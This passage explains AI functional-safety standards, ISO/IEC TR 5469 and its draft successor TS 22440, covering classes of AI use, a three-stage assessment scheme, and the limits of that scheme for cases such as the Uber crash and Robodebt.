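A second scale describes how the AI is used. At one end, AI carries out the safety function and can act automatically. Further down, engineers use it only while designing the system. At the other end, it has no part in the safety function and is separated well enough that it can't interfere. The neural network that controls a dam can be in Class III if a simple written rule prevents an overflow whatever the network does, because the safety argument depends on the rule.

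For technologies outside Class I, the report recommends dividing the system into three stages (acquiring data, deriving knowledge from data and people, and producing outputs) and setting criteria for each. Such an assessment of the car in the Uber crash would have had to cover both the learned labels and the written rules that used them. The scheme would not have helped with Robodebt, because the report defines "harm" as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which does not cover a false debt.

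TR 5469 only gives information, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. TS 22440 was still a draft in June 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The draft includes an appendix on classifying and approving AI tools that engineers use to build other systems. The slides also list ED-324, a separate aviation standard for machine learning, due to be published at the end of 2026.
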